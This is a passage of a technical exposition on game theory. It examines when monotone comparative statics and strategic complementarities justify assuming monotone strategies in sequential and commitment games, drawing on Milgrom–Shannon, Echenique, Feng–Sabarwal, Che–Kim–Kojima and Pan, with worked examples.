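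*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) replaces these assumptions with the weaker conditions of quasisupermodularity and single-crossing, and shows that they are necessary as well as sufficient. Necessary here means that if single-crossing fails, there is some set of available actions from which the best choices do not rise, though it may not be the set the player actually has. With only two actions this qualification disappears, because {0,1} is the only set that offers a choice.

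The one-dimensional case has a short proof. Take a player who moves last and alone, so that the history fixes all the other players' actions. Let a be a best reply after the lower history L, and b a best reply after the higher history H. If a ≤ b, there is nothing to prove, so suppose a > b.

1. Since a is a best reply after L, u(a,L) ≥ u(b,L).
2. By single-crossing, u(a,H) ≥ u(b,H). Since b is a best reply after H, a must be one too.
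3. If b were not a best reply after L, then u(a,L) > u(b,L), and the strict part of single-crossing would give u(a,H) > u(b,H). That contradicts b's being a best reply after H. So b is a best reply after L.

The strong set order therefore requires both sets to contain both actions. So neither the highest nor the lowest best reply falls as the history rises. A last mover who always picks the highest best reply, or always picks the lowest, has a monotone strategy.

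With actions 0 and 1, a best-reply set can only be {0}, {1} or {0,1}. A lower and a higher history can therefore have nine possible pairs of best-reply sets, and single-crossing holds for exactly the six pairs that satisfy the strong set order.

| Best replies after L | Best replies after H | Strong set order | Can the chosen action fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0}, {1} or {0,1} | holds | no |
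| {1} | {1} | holds | no |
| {0,1} | {1} | holds | no |
| {0,1} | {0,1} | holds | yes |
| {0,1} | {0} | fails | yes |
| {1} | {0} or {0,1} | fails | yes |

For a single last mover, the whole gap between "the set rises" and "the action rises" is in the fourth row.

### A player who doesn't care

Suppose player 1 moves first, each player chooses 0 or 1, and payoffs are u₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and u₂ = 0. Player 2 might be an official on a fixed salary who can grant or withhold a permit. Player 2's best-reply set is {0,1} after either choice, and the strong set order counts a constant set as increasing. But player 2 may still choose 1 after seeing 0, and 0 after seeing 1. Player 1 then gets 2 from choosing 0 and 1 from choosing 1, and so chooses 0, the dominated action. These strategies are subgame perfect, and the payoffs even satisfy increasing differences.

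Strict single-crossing makes every selection monotone, meaning that the player's action after H is never lower than after L, however the player picks among best replies. The condition requires that whenever a player likes a higher action at least as much as a lower one after L, the player strictly prefers the higher action after H. In the proof above, step 2 would then give u(a,H) > u(b,H), which is impossible if b is a best reply after H, so a > b can't happen. Amir and Rietzke call the resulting relation between the sets "completely lower", meaning that every best reply after L is no higher than every best reply after H. Vives and Vravosinos report the same conclusion for strictly supermodular games, in which payoffs have strictly increasing differences in a player's own actions and the others'.

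Shannon's *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* (1995) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two forms of monotonicity. The weak form guarantees that some increasing selection exists, and the strong form rules out a decreasing one. Deriving monotone strategies from optimal play requires the strong form, because the weak form shows only that players could use such strategies.

Pan's conditions on the payoffs imply the strong form for a single last mover. Suppose a player were indifferent between 0 and 1 against both L and H. The strict part of common interests makes the player's best payoff higher against H than against L, so u(1,H) > u(0,L). The strict part of deviation-proofness then gives u(1,H) > u(0,H), which contradicts indifference against H. The official in the example always gets 0, which violates common interests. If the official's salary rose by 1 whenever player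 1 acted, common interests would hold but deviation-proofness would fail.

Ties among best replies can also arise in ordinary pricing. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, a working paper last revised in March 2026, point out that price competition with identical goods violates single-crossing. Suppose two firms compete for one buyer, who takes the cheaper offer and splits the purchase if the prices are equal. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the follower's unit cost is 5. If the leader charges 3, the follower can't make a profit, and every price from 4 to 10 is a best reply that earns 0. If the leader charges 8, the only best reply is 7, which earns 2. The follower can therefore optimally answer 3 with 10 and 8 with 7, lowering its price when the leader raises its own.

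The strong set order fails here in only one direction, since the highest best reply falls from 10 to 7 but the lowest rises from 4 to 7. Che and colleagues handle such cases with one-sided versions of the theorems. These need only half of single-crossing and imply only that the lowest best replies and the lowest equilibria do not fall.

When there are infinitely many actions, there may be no monotone selection at all. Shannon and Milgrom stated a theorem, credited to Veinott's unpublished lecture notes, that every "weakly ascending" family of sets has a monotone selection. A family is weakly ascending if, for any two of its sets and any pair of elements, one from each, either the join lies in the higher set or the meet lies in the lower one. Kukushkin (2007) gave a counterexample. Let the set at parameter t be all numbers above 0 and up to 1 − t, for t below 1, and let it be {1} at t = 1.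 The meet always lies in the lower set, so the family is weakly ascending. But any selection starts at some positive number, and as t approaches 1 the sets shrink until they lie entirely below that number. Kukushkin restores the result by requiring each set to contain the limits of its chains. Finite sets always do, so the problem arises only in models with infinitely many actions, such as those in which players can choose any amount of money.

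### Followers who move together

Strict single-crossing does not rule out the threat against the leader in the three-player example, where players 2 and 3 want to match each other. The followers' equilibrium set is {(0,0),(1,1)} after either choice by player 1. Because this constant set is a sublattice, it is weakly increasing in player 1's choice in the strong set order. The followers can still play (1,1) after 0 and (0,0) after 1.

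Both followers' payoffs satisfy strict single-crossing, so every selection from player 2's best replies rises with the actions of players 1 and 3. Player 2's strategy can still fall with the history because player 2 also responds to player 3's action. When player 1 moves from 0 to 1, player 3 drops from 1 to 0, so player 2 goes from facing (0,1) to facing (1,0). These pairs are unranked, so monotone best replies do not restrict how player 2's action changes between them. Player 3's drop makes player 2's drop a best reply, and vice versa.

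Unlike the official's indifference, this can't be removed by a small change in payoffs, because each follower strictly prefers to match the other, by a margin of 1. As an earlier section showed, the threat disappears only once player 1's action adds more than 1 to a follower's return from acting. The followers' equilibrium set is then {(0,0),(1,1)} after 0 and {(1,1)} after 1, so every equilibrium after the higher history is at least as high as every equilibrium after the lower one. Every selection is monotone exactly when the equilibrium sets are ranked this way. An earlier version of Che and colleagues' paper, *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics* from 2021, calls this ranking "virtually impossible" for equilibria in general. It requires the highest equilibrium at the low history to be no higher than the lowest one at the high history, which can't hold if the set has two members and doesn't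 change.

Comparative statics offers one argument for monotone selection. Vives and Vravosinos report that if players start from an equilibrium, a parameter rises, and the players keep adjusting by best replies, they end up at an equilibrium at least as high as the first. Suppose player 1's action adds 0.5 to each follower's return from acting. Followers who are at (1,1) when player 1 switches from 0 to 1 have even more reason to act, so they stay there rather than move to (0,0). But this argument assumes that the followers were already playing (1,1). In an order-of-moves game they move once, after one history, and have no previous equilibrium to adjust from. The argument is more persuasive when the same people play repeatedly with varying first moves.

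Vives and Vravosinos also cite Echenique's result that an equilibrium is unstable if it falls continuously as a parameter rises. This applies to the equilibrium in which the followers randomise. With the same 0.5, they act with probability 0.5 after player 1 chooses 0 and with probability 0.25 after player 1 chooses 1. The equilibrium is unstable because a follower who thinks the other is even slightly more likely to act than that will act for certain. The result does not apply to the threat, which jumps between two stable equilibria.

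### When the equilibrium set moves

The followers' equilibrium set can also change in a way that violates the strong set order, even though all the payoffs are complementary. Let a leader choose h, which is 0 or 1, and let three followers then move together:

- u₁ = a₁(2a₂ − 1)
- u₂ = a₂(2a₁ − 1)
- u₃ = a₃(2a₁a₂ − 2.5 + h)

Players 1 and 2 want to match each other and don't care about h or about player 3. Player 3 never wants to act unless players 1 and 2 both do. If both act, player 3 gets −0.5 from acting when h = 0, and 0.5 when h = 1. So the equilibria are (0,0,0) and (1,1,0) at h = 0, and (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) at h = 1.

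The equilibrium set does not increase in the strong set order from h = 0 to h = 1. The profile (1,1,0) is an equilibrium at h = 0 and (0,0,0) is an equilibrium at h = 1, so the strong set order would require their join, (1,1,0), to be an equilibrium at h = 1. It isn't, because player 3 would switch to 1.

The weak set order holds, which requires only that each element of the lower set be at or below some element of the higher set, and that each element of the higher set be at or above some element of the lower set. Here (1,1,0) in the lower set is below (1,1,1) in the higher set, and (0,0,0) belongs to both.

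This pattern is typical of games with strategic complementarities. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the players' best replies, meaning that each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. In a game with finitely many actions, if everyone starts at 1 and all players repeatedly switch to their highest best replies, actions can only fall, so the process stops, and it stops at the largest equilibrium. At h = 0 player 3 drops out and the process ends at (1,1,0), while at h = 1 nobody drops out. If a rise in a parameter strengthens every player's incentive to act, the actions at each step are at least as high as before, and so is the equilibrium where the process stops. Starting from 0 with the lowest best replies gives the same result for the smallest equilibrium. The largest and smallest equilibria therefore rise or stay the same, so the set of equilibria rises in the weak set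 order. Equilibria in between can appear or vanish.

The 2021 version of Che and colleagues' paper shows that, for sublattices, the strong set order is equivalent to the weak one plus two properties. The union of the two sets must be a sublattice, and neither set may skip an element of the other that lies between two of its own members. In the example, the union consists of (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), which are all ranked, so it is a sublattice. The second property fails because the set at h = 1 contains (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) but not (1,1,0), which lies between them. Che and colleagues argue that little is lost by giving up these two properties, because they are symmetric in the two sets and so don't indicate which set is higher. They also see no obvious way to restore the strong order by strengthening complementarity, short of assuming a unique equilibrium.

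With more followers, an equilibrium set can even fail the strong set order when compared with itself. Let players 1 and 2 match each other, let players 3 and 4 match each other, and let player 5 earn a₅(2a₁a₃ − 1). The equilibria are (0,0,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0,0), (0,0,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1,1). The join of the two middle ones is (1,1,1,1,0), which is not an equilibrium because player 5 would switch to 1. The set is therefore not a sublattice, though it is a lattice in its own right, as Vives and Vravosinos note for such games generally, because (1,1,1,1,1) is the lowest equilibrium above both middle ones. If a leader who has no effect on these five players raises its action, their equilibrium set does not rise, even weakly, in the strong set order.

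### What Pan's restriction adds

In a footnote, Pan gives a theoretical reason for monotone strategies, which is to obtain a form of comparative statics "stronger than the strong set order". The example of the leader and two followers shows why, because the strong set order holds there and the threat survives. But the restriction to monotone strategies limits which combinations of equilibria the players may choose across histories. It leaves the equilibrium set after each history unchanged and doesn't rank these sets, although "stronger" suggests a tighter ranking of them.

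| | Two matching followers | Followers who face h | Five followers, irrelevant leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria after the lower history | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Equilibria after the higher history | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Strong set order | holds | fails | fails |
| Weak set order | holds | holds | holds |
| Combinations in which nobody's action falls | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 16 |

In the game with h, monotonicity excludes the combination of (1,1,0) after h = 0 and (0,0,0) after h = 1. If the leader earns h + a₁ + a₂ + a₃, the followers can use this combination to keep the leader at h = 0, where the leader gets 2 instead of 1. The same threat is therefore available whether or not the strong set order holds, and monotonicity removes it in both cases. So a proof that the equilibrium sets rise in the strong set order, or in any order that counts an unchanged set as having risen, is no evidence that players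 use monotone strategies.

Even with the restriction, Pan's results on outcomes hold only in the weak order. As the organiser adds commitment rounds, the highest and lowest monotone equilibrium outcomes don't fall, but an outcome between them can disappear. In one example, the stage game has equilibria in which either of two groups of three acts alone, both groups act together, or everybody acts. Adding a second round removes only the equilibrium in which just the two groups act. Pan also shows that the least monotone equilibrium of a commitment game rises when a parameter makes everyone keener to act.

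### Beyond full lattices

Much of the theory assumes that the available choices form a lattice, but randomised choices often don't. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Che and colleagues give the example of a player who makes two yes-or-no decisions. One lottery gives (1,1) or (0,0) with equal chances, and another gives (1,0) or (0,1) with equal chances. Under stochastic dominance, which ranks a lottery higher if it puts more weight on high outcomes, there is no single highest lottery below both, as a lattice requires. An equal chance of (0,0) or (1,0) is below both, and so is an equal chance of (0,0) or (0,1). Neither of these ranks above the other, and no lottery below the original two ranks above both of them.

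Che and colleagues therefore replace the lattice with a "pseudo lattice", in which a pair may have several lowest upper bounds and highest lower bounds. Any finite set with a largest and a smallest member qualifies. They show that best replies that rise in the appropriate sense still produce a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and that when the best replies shift up, the equilibrium set still rises in the weak set order. In supermodular games, the largest and smallest equilibria involve no randomising even when players may randomise, so every randomised equilibrium lies between them. For example, the two followers' coin-tossing equilibrium lies between (0,0) and (1,1).

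Che and colleagues also cover trembling-hand perfect equilibria, which are the limits of equilibria in games where every player makes every possible mistake with a small probability. This refinement doesn't remove the threat. Both (0,0) and (1,1) are strict equilibria between the two followers, so both survive small mistakes, and the followers can still switch between them in the wrong direction. They prove that the set of perfect equilibria rises in the weak set order, which allows such switches.

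Amir and Rietzke relax a different assumption, that payoffs are quasisupermodular, which matters when a follower chooses several things at once. To compare choices after two histories, Milgrom and Shannon's theorem would require a quasisupermodular payoff after both. Amir and Rietzke show that it is enough to find one quasisupermodular function between the two payoffs, such that the case for higher choices gets weakly stronger from the low-history payoff to this function and from this function to the high-history payoff. In their example, a polluting firm chooses output and research under either an emissions tax or a research subsidy. If the firm's profit without any policy is quasisupermodular, optimal output and research are higher under the subsidy than under the tax, even if the payoffs under the two policies are not quasisupermodular. When the follower chooses only one thing, the new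 condition reduces to single-crossing and adds nothing to Milgrom and Shannon's theorem.

These results all concern players whose payoffs depend directly on the history and on each other's current actions, as they do in the last period. A player who moves earlier must also account for later replies, and complementarity may not survive once payoffs include them. In Pan's free-riding game every payoff has increasing differences, yet when the players move in the order 1, 2, 3, player 2 acts only if player 1 has not. Supermodularity survives when the same player makes the later choice to maximise the same payoff, but here player 3 makes it to maximise a different one. Applying the Milgrom–Shannon theorem period by period therefore works only if single-crossing holds for the payoffs with later replies included. Echenique (2004) avoids this problem by imposing complementarity on whole strategies,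 which is a far more demanding condition.

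## Why complementarity between whole strategies is a different condition

In a paper on a sequential game, "strategic complementarities" can mean either of two conditions. The first is that a single strategy is monotone, meaning that the player's action never falls as the history rises. The second is that a player's best strategy doesn't fall when an opponent switches to a higher strategy. (A strategy is higher than another if it prescribes at least as high an action after every history and a higher action after at least one history.) A game can satisfy either condition without the other, so a theorem about complementarity between whole strategies doesn't justify assuming that strategies are monotone.

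### A leader facing a copier

A leader L moves first and a follower F moves second. The leader's payoff is 2a_F − a_L, so the leader gains 2 if the follower acts and pays 1 to act. For any fixed action of the follower, acting costs the leader exactly 1, so the payoff satisfies increasing differences, though only just. The follower has four possible strategies:

| Follower's strategy | Leader's payoff from 0 | Leader's payoff from 1 | Leader's best action |
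|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Always act | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As the follower's strategy rises from "never act" to "copy" to "always act", the leader's best action goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Against a copier, the leader acts because this makes the follower act too. A follower who always acts helps the leader even more, but the leader then has no reason to act, since the follower will act anyway.

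Suppose the follower wants to match the leader, with payoff a_F(2a_L − 1). In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the leader acts and the follower copies the leader. This equilibrium is monotone, although the game lacks complementarity between whole strategies.

Pan's deviation-proof condition excludes this leader, whose payoff has the same form as those of the two free-riders in the earlier three-player example.

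### What Pan's conditions add

Excluding that payoff isn't enough to make whole strategies complementary. Suppose the leader's payoff is a_L + 2a_F, which satisfies all three of Pan's conditions. If the follower never acts, the leader gets 1 from acting and 0 from staying out, so it acts. If the follower does the opposite of what the leader does, the leader gets 1 from acting and 2 from staying out, so it stays out. The follower's second strategy is higher than its first, but the leader's best action is lower.

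The failure comes from a follower strategy that isn't monotone. If followers can use only monotone strategies, Pan's conditions make the leader's best action rise with their strategies. Suppose the followers reply to the leader's actions 0 and 1 with R₀ and R₁ under their original strategies, and with S₀ and S₁ under higher strategies. If 1 is a best reply to the original strategies, then u(1,R₁) ≥ u(0,R₀), and three steps follow.

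1. Since R₁ is at least as high as R₀, deviation-proofness gives u(1,R₁) ≥ u(0,R₁).
2. Since S₁ is at least as high as R₁, single-crossing gives u(1,S₁) ≥ u(0,S₁). So u(1,S₁) is the leader's best payoff against S₁.
3. Since S₁ is at least as high as S₀, common interests makes this at least the best payoff against S₀, and so at least u(0,S₀).

The leader therefore still wants to act. The strict parts of the conditions preserve a strict preference in the same way. Steps 1 and 3 each need one of the followers' strategies to be monotone. A modeller can assume monotone strategies to give the leader's problem this kind of complementarity, but citing the complementarity as a reason for the assumption would then be circular.

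### Echenique's theorem

Echenique (2004), in *Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities*, assumes complementarity between whole strategies and studies what it implies for subgame perfect equilibria. Feng and Sabarwal (2020), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games*, restate the definition. Each player's payoff must be quasisupermodular in the player's own strategy and satisfy single-crossing between that strategy and the others' strategies. Both conditions must hold in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning the part of the game that follows a given history. Quasisupermodularity is automatic for a single choice between 0 and 1, but it is a real restriction here because a strategy is a list of choices, one for each history.

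As in a one-shot game, rising best replies guarantee a largest and a smallest Nash equilibrium. But a best reply need not be optimal after histories that play never reaches, so some of these equilibria rest on empty threats, such as the incumbent's threat to fight an entrant. Echenique therefore counts a strategy as a reply only if it is optimal after every history. The fixed points of these replies are the subgame perfect equilibria.

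Echenique proves that, in a game that meets the definition, these equilibria form a nonempty complete lattice. This means that for any collection of them there is a lowest equilibrium at or above them all and a highest one at or below them all. In particular, there is a smallest equilibrium, which an organiser needs to plan for the worst case. The proof does not assume monotone strategies.

Echenique's definition is restrictive enough to exclude the game with a leader and two matching followers. The definition implies that a smallest equilibrium exists, and this game has none. An equilibrium below both the one with the threat and the one in which the followers never act would have nobody acting after any history, and the leader would then deviate.

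Echenique concluded that very few games meet the definition, and called this surprising in an earlier version of the paper (Echenique 2000). According to Feng and Sabarwal, Echenique's examples include games that intuitively have complementarities but fail the definition, and simple games that can't be made to satisfy it.

Suppose the follower in a two-period order-of-moves game always gains 1 by acting, so that u_F = a_F. This payoff has increasing differences in the players' actions, and the only sensible strategy is "always act". But if the leader plays 0, "do the opposite" is also a best reply, because it differs from "always act" only after the leader plays 1. Likewise, if the leader plays 1, "copy" is also a best reply. The strong set order would then require "never act", the meet of "do the opposite" and "copy", to be a best reply when the leader plays 0, but it earns 0 instead of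 1. The payoff conditions on whole strategies fail too. "Do the opposite" beats "never act" when the leader plays 0 but only ties with it when the leader plays 1, whereas single-crossing requires the strict preference to persist.

### Changing the order on strategies

Choosing the order after seeing the equilibria can give most games complementarities. *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2001) does this for any game with at least two pure-strategy Nash equilibria. It ranks one equilibrium below every other strategy profile and another above every other profile, and leaves the rest unranked. Best replies then rise in the weak sense that, for any two ranked profiles, some best reply to the higher one is at least as high as some best reply to the lower one.

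The game with the copying follower qualifies. If the two players choose whole strategies at once, its Nash equilibria are "leader stays out, follower never acts" and "leader acts, follower copies". Under Echenique's order, the second equilibrium can be the highest profile, ranked above "leader acts, follower always acts", although a copier never does more than a follower who always acts. Such an order doesn't depend on which actions or histories are higher, so it can't help justify monotone strategies. Echenique treats the result as negative because it means that complementarity alone yields very few predictions.

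### How rare the payoff conditions are

Feng and Sabarwal measure how restrictive this condition is in the smallest game where two players both move twice. Each player chooses low or high in stage one, both see the result, and each chooses low or high again. Players may go back from high to low and payoffs can depend on both stages, so this is neither an order-of-moves game nor a commitment game. There are 16 possible endings with a payoff for each player, so 32 numbers describe the payoffs. A strategy consists of a first action and a reply to each of the four possible stage-one outcomes, so each player has 32 strategies.

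They prove that a player whose payoff meets Echenique's conditions must be indifferent between low and high in stage two whenever the players chose differently in stage one. For player 1 after the history (low, high), the proof has two parts, one for each condition.

- Quasisupermodularity: player 2 starts high. Compare player 1's strategy "start low, and play high after (low, high)" with "start high, and play low after (low, high)", where the two agree after every other history. Their join starts high, so it leads to (high, high) and pays exactly what the second strategy pays. Because raising the second strategy to the join gains nothing, quasisupermodularity doesn't allow the first strategy to beat the meet, which starts low and plays low after (low, high). So high can't be strictly better than low at that point.
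- Single-crossing: player 1 starts low in any case and considers whether to play low or high after (low, high). If player 2 starts low, the choice makes no difference, because play never gets there. When player 2 switches to starting high, single-crossing requires the higher strategy to remain at least as good. So low can't be strictly better either.

The same reasoning applies after (high, low). The games that satisfy the conditions therefore have measure zero, so drawing the 32 payoffs at random from a continuous distribution would produce such a game with probability zero. Adding a third player makes the conditions more restrictive, since each player must be indifferent after six of the eight stage-one outcomes.

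### When best replies rise anyway

The payoff conditions are sufficient for best replies to rise, but in these games they are far from necessary. Feng and Sabarwal describe exactly when best replies rise for two players, assuming that no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. For each first action of the rival, the player must have a first action that is best regardless of the rival's plan for stage two. This first action can't be lower when the rival starts high than when the rival starts low. In stage two, the player must want to choose low if the rival started low, and high if the rival started high. Finally, the worst payoff from following this path must exceed the best payoff from starting the other way.

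The set of games in which both players meet this description has infinite measure, and Vives and Vravosinos accordingly describe the class as "significantly richer" than the one with supermodular payoffs. But the space of all games also has infinite measure, so the set can still be a small part of it. If every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, a given player meets the description with probability 1/192, and both do with probability 1/36,864. Real games aren't random draws, but a modeller shouldn't expect the property to hold without checking.

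With three players, the larger class also has measure zero. Take three cases in which players 2 and 3 both start low, only player 3 starts high, and both start high. Player 1's planned reply to seeing only player 3 start high doesn't affect its payoff in the first and last cases, so its best strategies there include both high and low replies. For the best strategies to rise from the first case to the middle one, high must be an optimal reply in the middle case. For them to rise from the middle case to the last one, low must be optimal there too. Player 1's payoffs must therefore contain an exact tie. Feng and Sabarwal construct three-player games with rising best replies, such as one in which a large firm and two small ones decide how aggressively to compete. In all of these games, each player is indifferent after two of the eight stage-one outcomes.

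More importantly for sequential games, the requirement on the first action means that a player's best first action doesn't depend on what the rival plans for stage two, so no promise or threat about stage two can influence it. The copier uses such a promise to induce the leader to act, and followers who punish a leader for acting influence the leader through such a threat.

### Feng and Sabarwal's example

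Two firms first choose between an old technology (low) and an expensive new one (high), and then choose low or high output. Investment has spillovers, so a firm that keeps the old technology gains if its rival invests. In the table, firm 1's action and payoff come first. Each firm's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two stages.

| Stage-one choices | Stage-one payoffs | Then (low, low) | Then (low, high) | Then (high, low) | Then (high, high) |
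|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (low, low) | 3, 3 | 15, 15 | 14, 5 | 5, 14 | 0, 0 |
| (low, high) | 1, −3 | 5, 5 | 4, 13 | 13, 10 | 14, 19 |
| (high, low) | −3, 1 | 5, 5 | 10, 13 | 13, 4 | 19, 14 |
| (high, high) | −4, −4 | 8, 8 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 17, 17 |

The game fails Echenique's payoff conditions, since firm 1 strictly prefers high output after (low, high). Each firm's best replies still rise with the other's strategy. If firm 2 starts low, firm 1 does best by starting low and then choosing low, which gives at least 3 + 14 = 17, while starting high gives at most −3 + 19 = 16. If firm 2 starts high, firm 1 does best by starting low and then choosing high, which gives at least 1 + 13 = 14, while starting high gives at most −4 + 17 = 13. Firm 1's best strategies in the second case are at least as high as those in the first in the strong set order, because their choices after other histories are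 unrestricted. The same holds for firm 2 by symmetry.

Backward induction gives the subgame perfect equilibria. In stage two, whatever the other firm does, each firm does better with low output after (low, low) and with high output after (low, high) or (high, low). After (high, high), the firms want to match each other, so (low, low) and (high, high) are both equilibria. In stage one, each firm prefers to start low, whichever of these two equilibria would follow (high, high). Against a rival that starts low, it gets 18 from starting low and 16 from starting high. Against a rival that starts high, it gets 15 from starting low and either 4 or 13 from starting high, depending on which equilibrium follows.

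There are therefore two subgame perfect equilibria, and they differ only in what the firms do after both have invested:

| Stage-one choices | Both firms' reply in the lower equilibrium | Both firms' reply in the higher equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (low, low) | low | low |
| (low, high) | high | high |
| (high, low) | high | high |
| (high, high) | low | high |

In the lower equilibrium, each firm produces high output after (low, high) but low output after the higher history (high, high). So the strategies aren't monotone in the history, although each firm's best strategy rises with the other's. Neither firm ever wants to start high, so when a firm responds optimally, what it would do after (high, high) never affects its payoff. The requirement that best replies rise therefore doesn't constrain that choice.

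The two equilibria form a complete lattice by Echenique's theorem, whose proof requires only that best replies rise in every subgame. But only the larger equilibrium is monotone, and a worst-case analysis would select the smaller one. That doesn't matter here, because both equilibria lead to the same play and pay each firm 18.

A small change to the payoffs leaves no monotone equilibrium. Suppose that when both firms have invested and both produce high, the market is so crowded that each gets −1 in stage two instead of 17. Low output is then better for each firm after (high, high), whatever the other does. The calculations behind the rising best replies still hold, because the change only makes starting high less attractive, and best replies still rise in each stage-two game. In the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, both firms now answer (low, high) with high and (high, high) with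 low.

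## Judging the threats that the restriction excludes

Even when actions or whole strategies are complements, players can respond to a higher history with a lower action. A modeller who rules out such responses therefore has to argue that real players wouldn't make them. Pan argues that strategies with such responses often create "credible but unreasonable threats", which the players making them gain nothing by carrying out.

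### Two players who would stop acting

Pan's Example 11 has four players:

- u₁ = a₁(2a₂ − 1)
- u₂ = a₂(2a₁ − 1)
- u₃ = a₃(2a₂a₄ − 1)
- u₄ = a₄(2a₁a₃ − 1)

Players 1 and 2 want to match each other, and players 3 and 4 do not affect them. Player 3 wants to act only if players 2 and 4 both do, and player 4 only if players 1 and 3 both do. The stage game has three equilibria: nobody acts, only players 1 and 2 act, or everybody acts.

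Suppose the four play a commitment game with two rounds. As in the two-player game, player 1 can always secure a payoff of 1 by committing in round 1. That is the most player 1 can get, and it requires both player 1 and player 2 to act. So players 1 and 2 act in every subgame perfect equilibrium. It remains only to determine whether players 3 and 4 also act.

Player 3 could try to start things off by committing in round 1. The other three then choose together in round 2, and their game has two equilibria:

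| Round 2, after player 3 commits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other three act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody else acts | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If player 3 expects the second equilibrium, player 3 waits, and the same holds for player 4. So there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which nobody commits in round 1 and only players 1 and 2 act in round 2. Players 3 and 4 wait because players 1 and 2 would stop acting if either player 3 or player 4 committed.

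Players 1 and 2 each lose a payoff of 1 by carrying out this threat. They also gain nothing if it succeeds, since they get 1 whether or not the other two join. Carrying it out is an equilibrium only because each of them would stop if the other did.

Monotone strategies exclude the threat by players 1 and 2 not to act if player 3 commits. Players 1 and 2 act at the lowest history, where nobody has committed, so they must also act after player 3 commits. Player 4 then acts as well, player 3 earns 1 instead of 0, and everybody acts in every monotone equilibrium.

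The threat need not be deliberate. Players 1 and 2 may both want to carry on, each fearing only that the other won't. The equilibrium requires only that player 3's commitment makes each of them expect the other to stop. To defend the restriction, the modeller therefore has to explain why a third player's high action wouldn't unsettle two people who were about to coordinate, as well as show that players don't like hurting themselves.

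### What the analyst loses without the restriction

Pan's other arguments concern the behaviour of the solution concept. Example 9 shows that a commitment game, like the order-of-moves game with the leader, can lack a lowest subgame perfect outcome. Slightly amended, its payoffs are:

- u₁ = a₁(4a₂ − 3) + 2a₃a₄a₅
- u₂ = a₂(4a₁ − 3) + 2a₃a₄a₅
- u₃ = a₃(2a₄a₅ − 1), and likewise for players 4 and 5

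(The printed version has 2a₂ − 1 and 2a₁ − 1 in the first two lines, which breaks the deviation-proof condition. If players 3, 4 and 5 act and player 2 doesn't, player 1 then gets 1 from acting. That is more than the 0 from staying out when nobody acts, but less than the 2 from staying out while those three act. Raising the loss from acting alone to 3 repairs this and leaves the argument intact.)

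Players 1 and 2 want to match each other, and both benefit if players 3, 4 and 5 all act. Each of those three wants to act only if the other two do. With two rounds, the four equilibria of the stage game fare as follows:

| Who acts | Payoffs of players 1 to 5 | Subgame perfect outcome? | Monotone equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | no | no |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes |
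| 3, 4 and 5 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | yes | no |
| Everybody | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |

Players 3, 4 and 5 can keep players 1 and 2 out by threatening to stop if either of them commits. Player 1 would then get 1 by committing, with player 2 following, but 2 by waiting. The only outcome below both the one where players 1 and 2 act and the one where players 3, 4 and 5 act is that nobody acts. That is not an equilibrium outcome, because player 1 could commit and get at least 1. So without the restriction, the organiser can't name any player who is certain to act.

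That is inconvenient, but less so than it looks. An organiser who only counts participants still knows that at least two people will act. And, as in the game with the leader, everybody prefers the outcome monotonicity rules out to the lowest one it keeps.

Pan's seven-player Example 10 shows the same difficulty when the organiser chooses between orders of moves. Its payoffs need the same repair. Under subgame perfection, one two-period order guarantees that players 1, 2 and 3 act, another guarantees that players 5, 6 and 7 act, and no two-period order guarantees all six, so no order is best.

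A more practical loss is what Pan calls reducibility. If some players act in every monotone equilibrium, the analyst can treat their actions as given and study the smaller game among the rest. This works because every monotone equilibrium outcome can also arise without anyone committing before the end, so these players act at the end even when nobody has committed. By monotonicity, they must also act after every other history.

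Subgame perfection doesn't allow this step. In Example 11, players 1 and 2 act in every subgame perfect equilibrium. If we take their actions as given, players 3 and 4 become a simple matching pair, and with two rounds such a pair always ends up acting. Yet the full game has an equilibrium in which players 3 and 4 stay out. It is a mistake to infer that players 1 and 2 would act whatever happens because they act in every equilibrium. Player 3's decision depends on what they would do after a commitment that is never made.

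The step can fail even when the game looks like two separate ones. In Pan's Example 12, repaired in the same way, players 1 and 2 have the same payoffs as in Example 11, while players 3 and 4 have u₃ = a₃(4a₄ − 3) + 2a₂ and u₄ = a₄(4a₃ − 3) + 2a₁. Each pair only needs to coordinate within itself, and would do so in two rounds if it played alone. But player 3 gets 2 when only players 1 and 2 act, and only 1 if player 3 commits, player 4 follows, and players 1 and 2 respond by stopping. So players 3 and 4 stay out, even though players 1 and 2 would lose by carrying out this threat and their payoffs don't depend on what players 3 and 4 do.

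### Equilibria that vanish when payoffs change slightly

Pan also objects that subgame perfect equilibria can depend on exact ties. In Example 13, players 1, 2 and 3 each get 2·min(a₁,a₂,a₃) minus their own action, so each wants to act only if the other two do. Player 4 gets 2·min(a₁,a₄,a₅) − a₄ and player 5 gets 2·min(a₄,a₅) − a₅. The commitment game has three rounds.

One subgame perfect outcome is that only players 1, 2 and 3 act. They wait until the last round and would stay out if player 4 or player 5 committed. If player 4 commits in round 1, the three have two rounds left but may still fail to act, because whoever commits in round 2 depends on two others who then choose simultaneously and may both stay out.

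Player 1 could change this outcome by committing in round 1. Players 2 and 3 would then be a matching pair with two rounds left, as would players 4 and 5, so everybody would act. But player 1 would still get 1 and so has no reason to do so.

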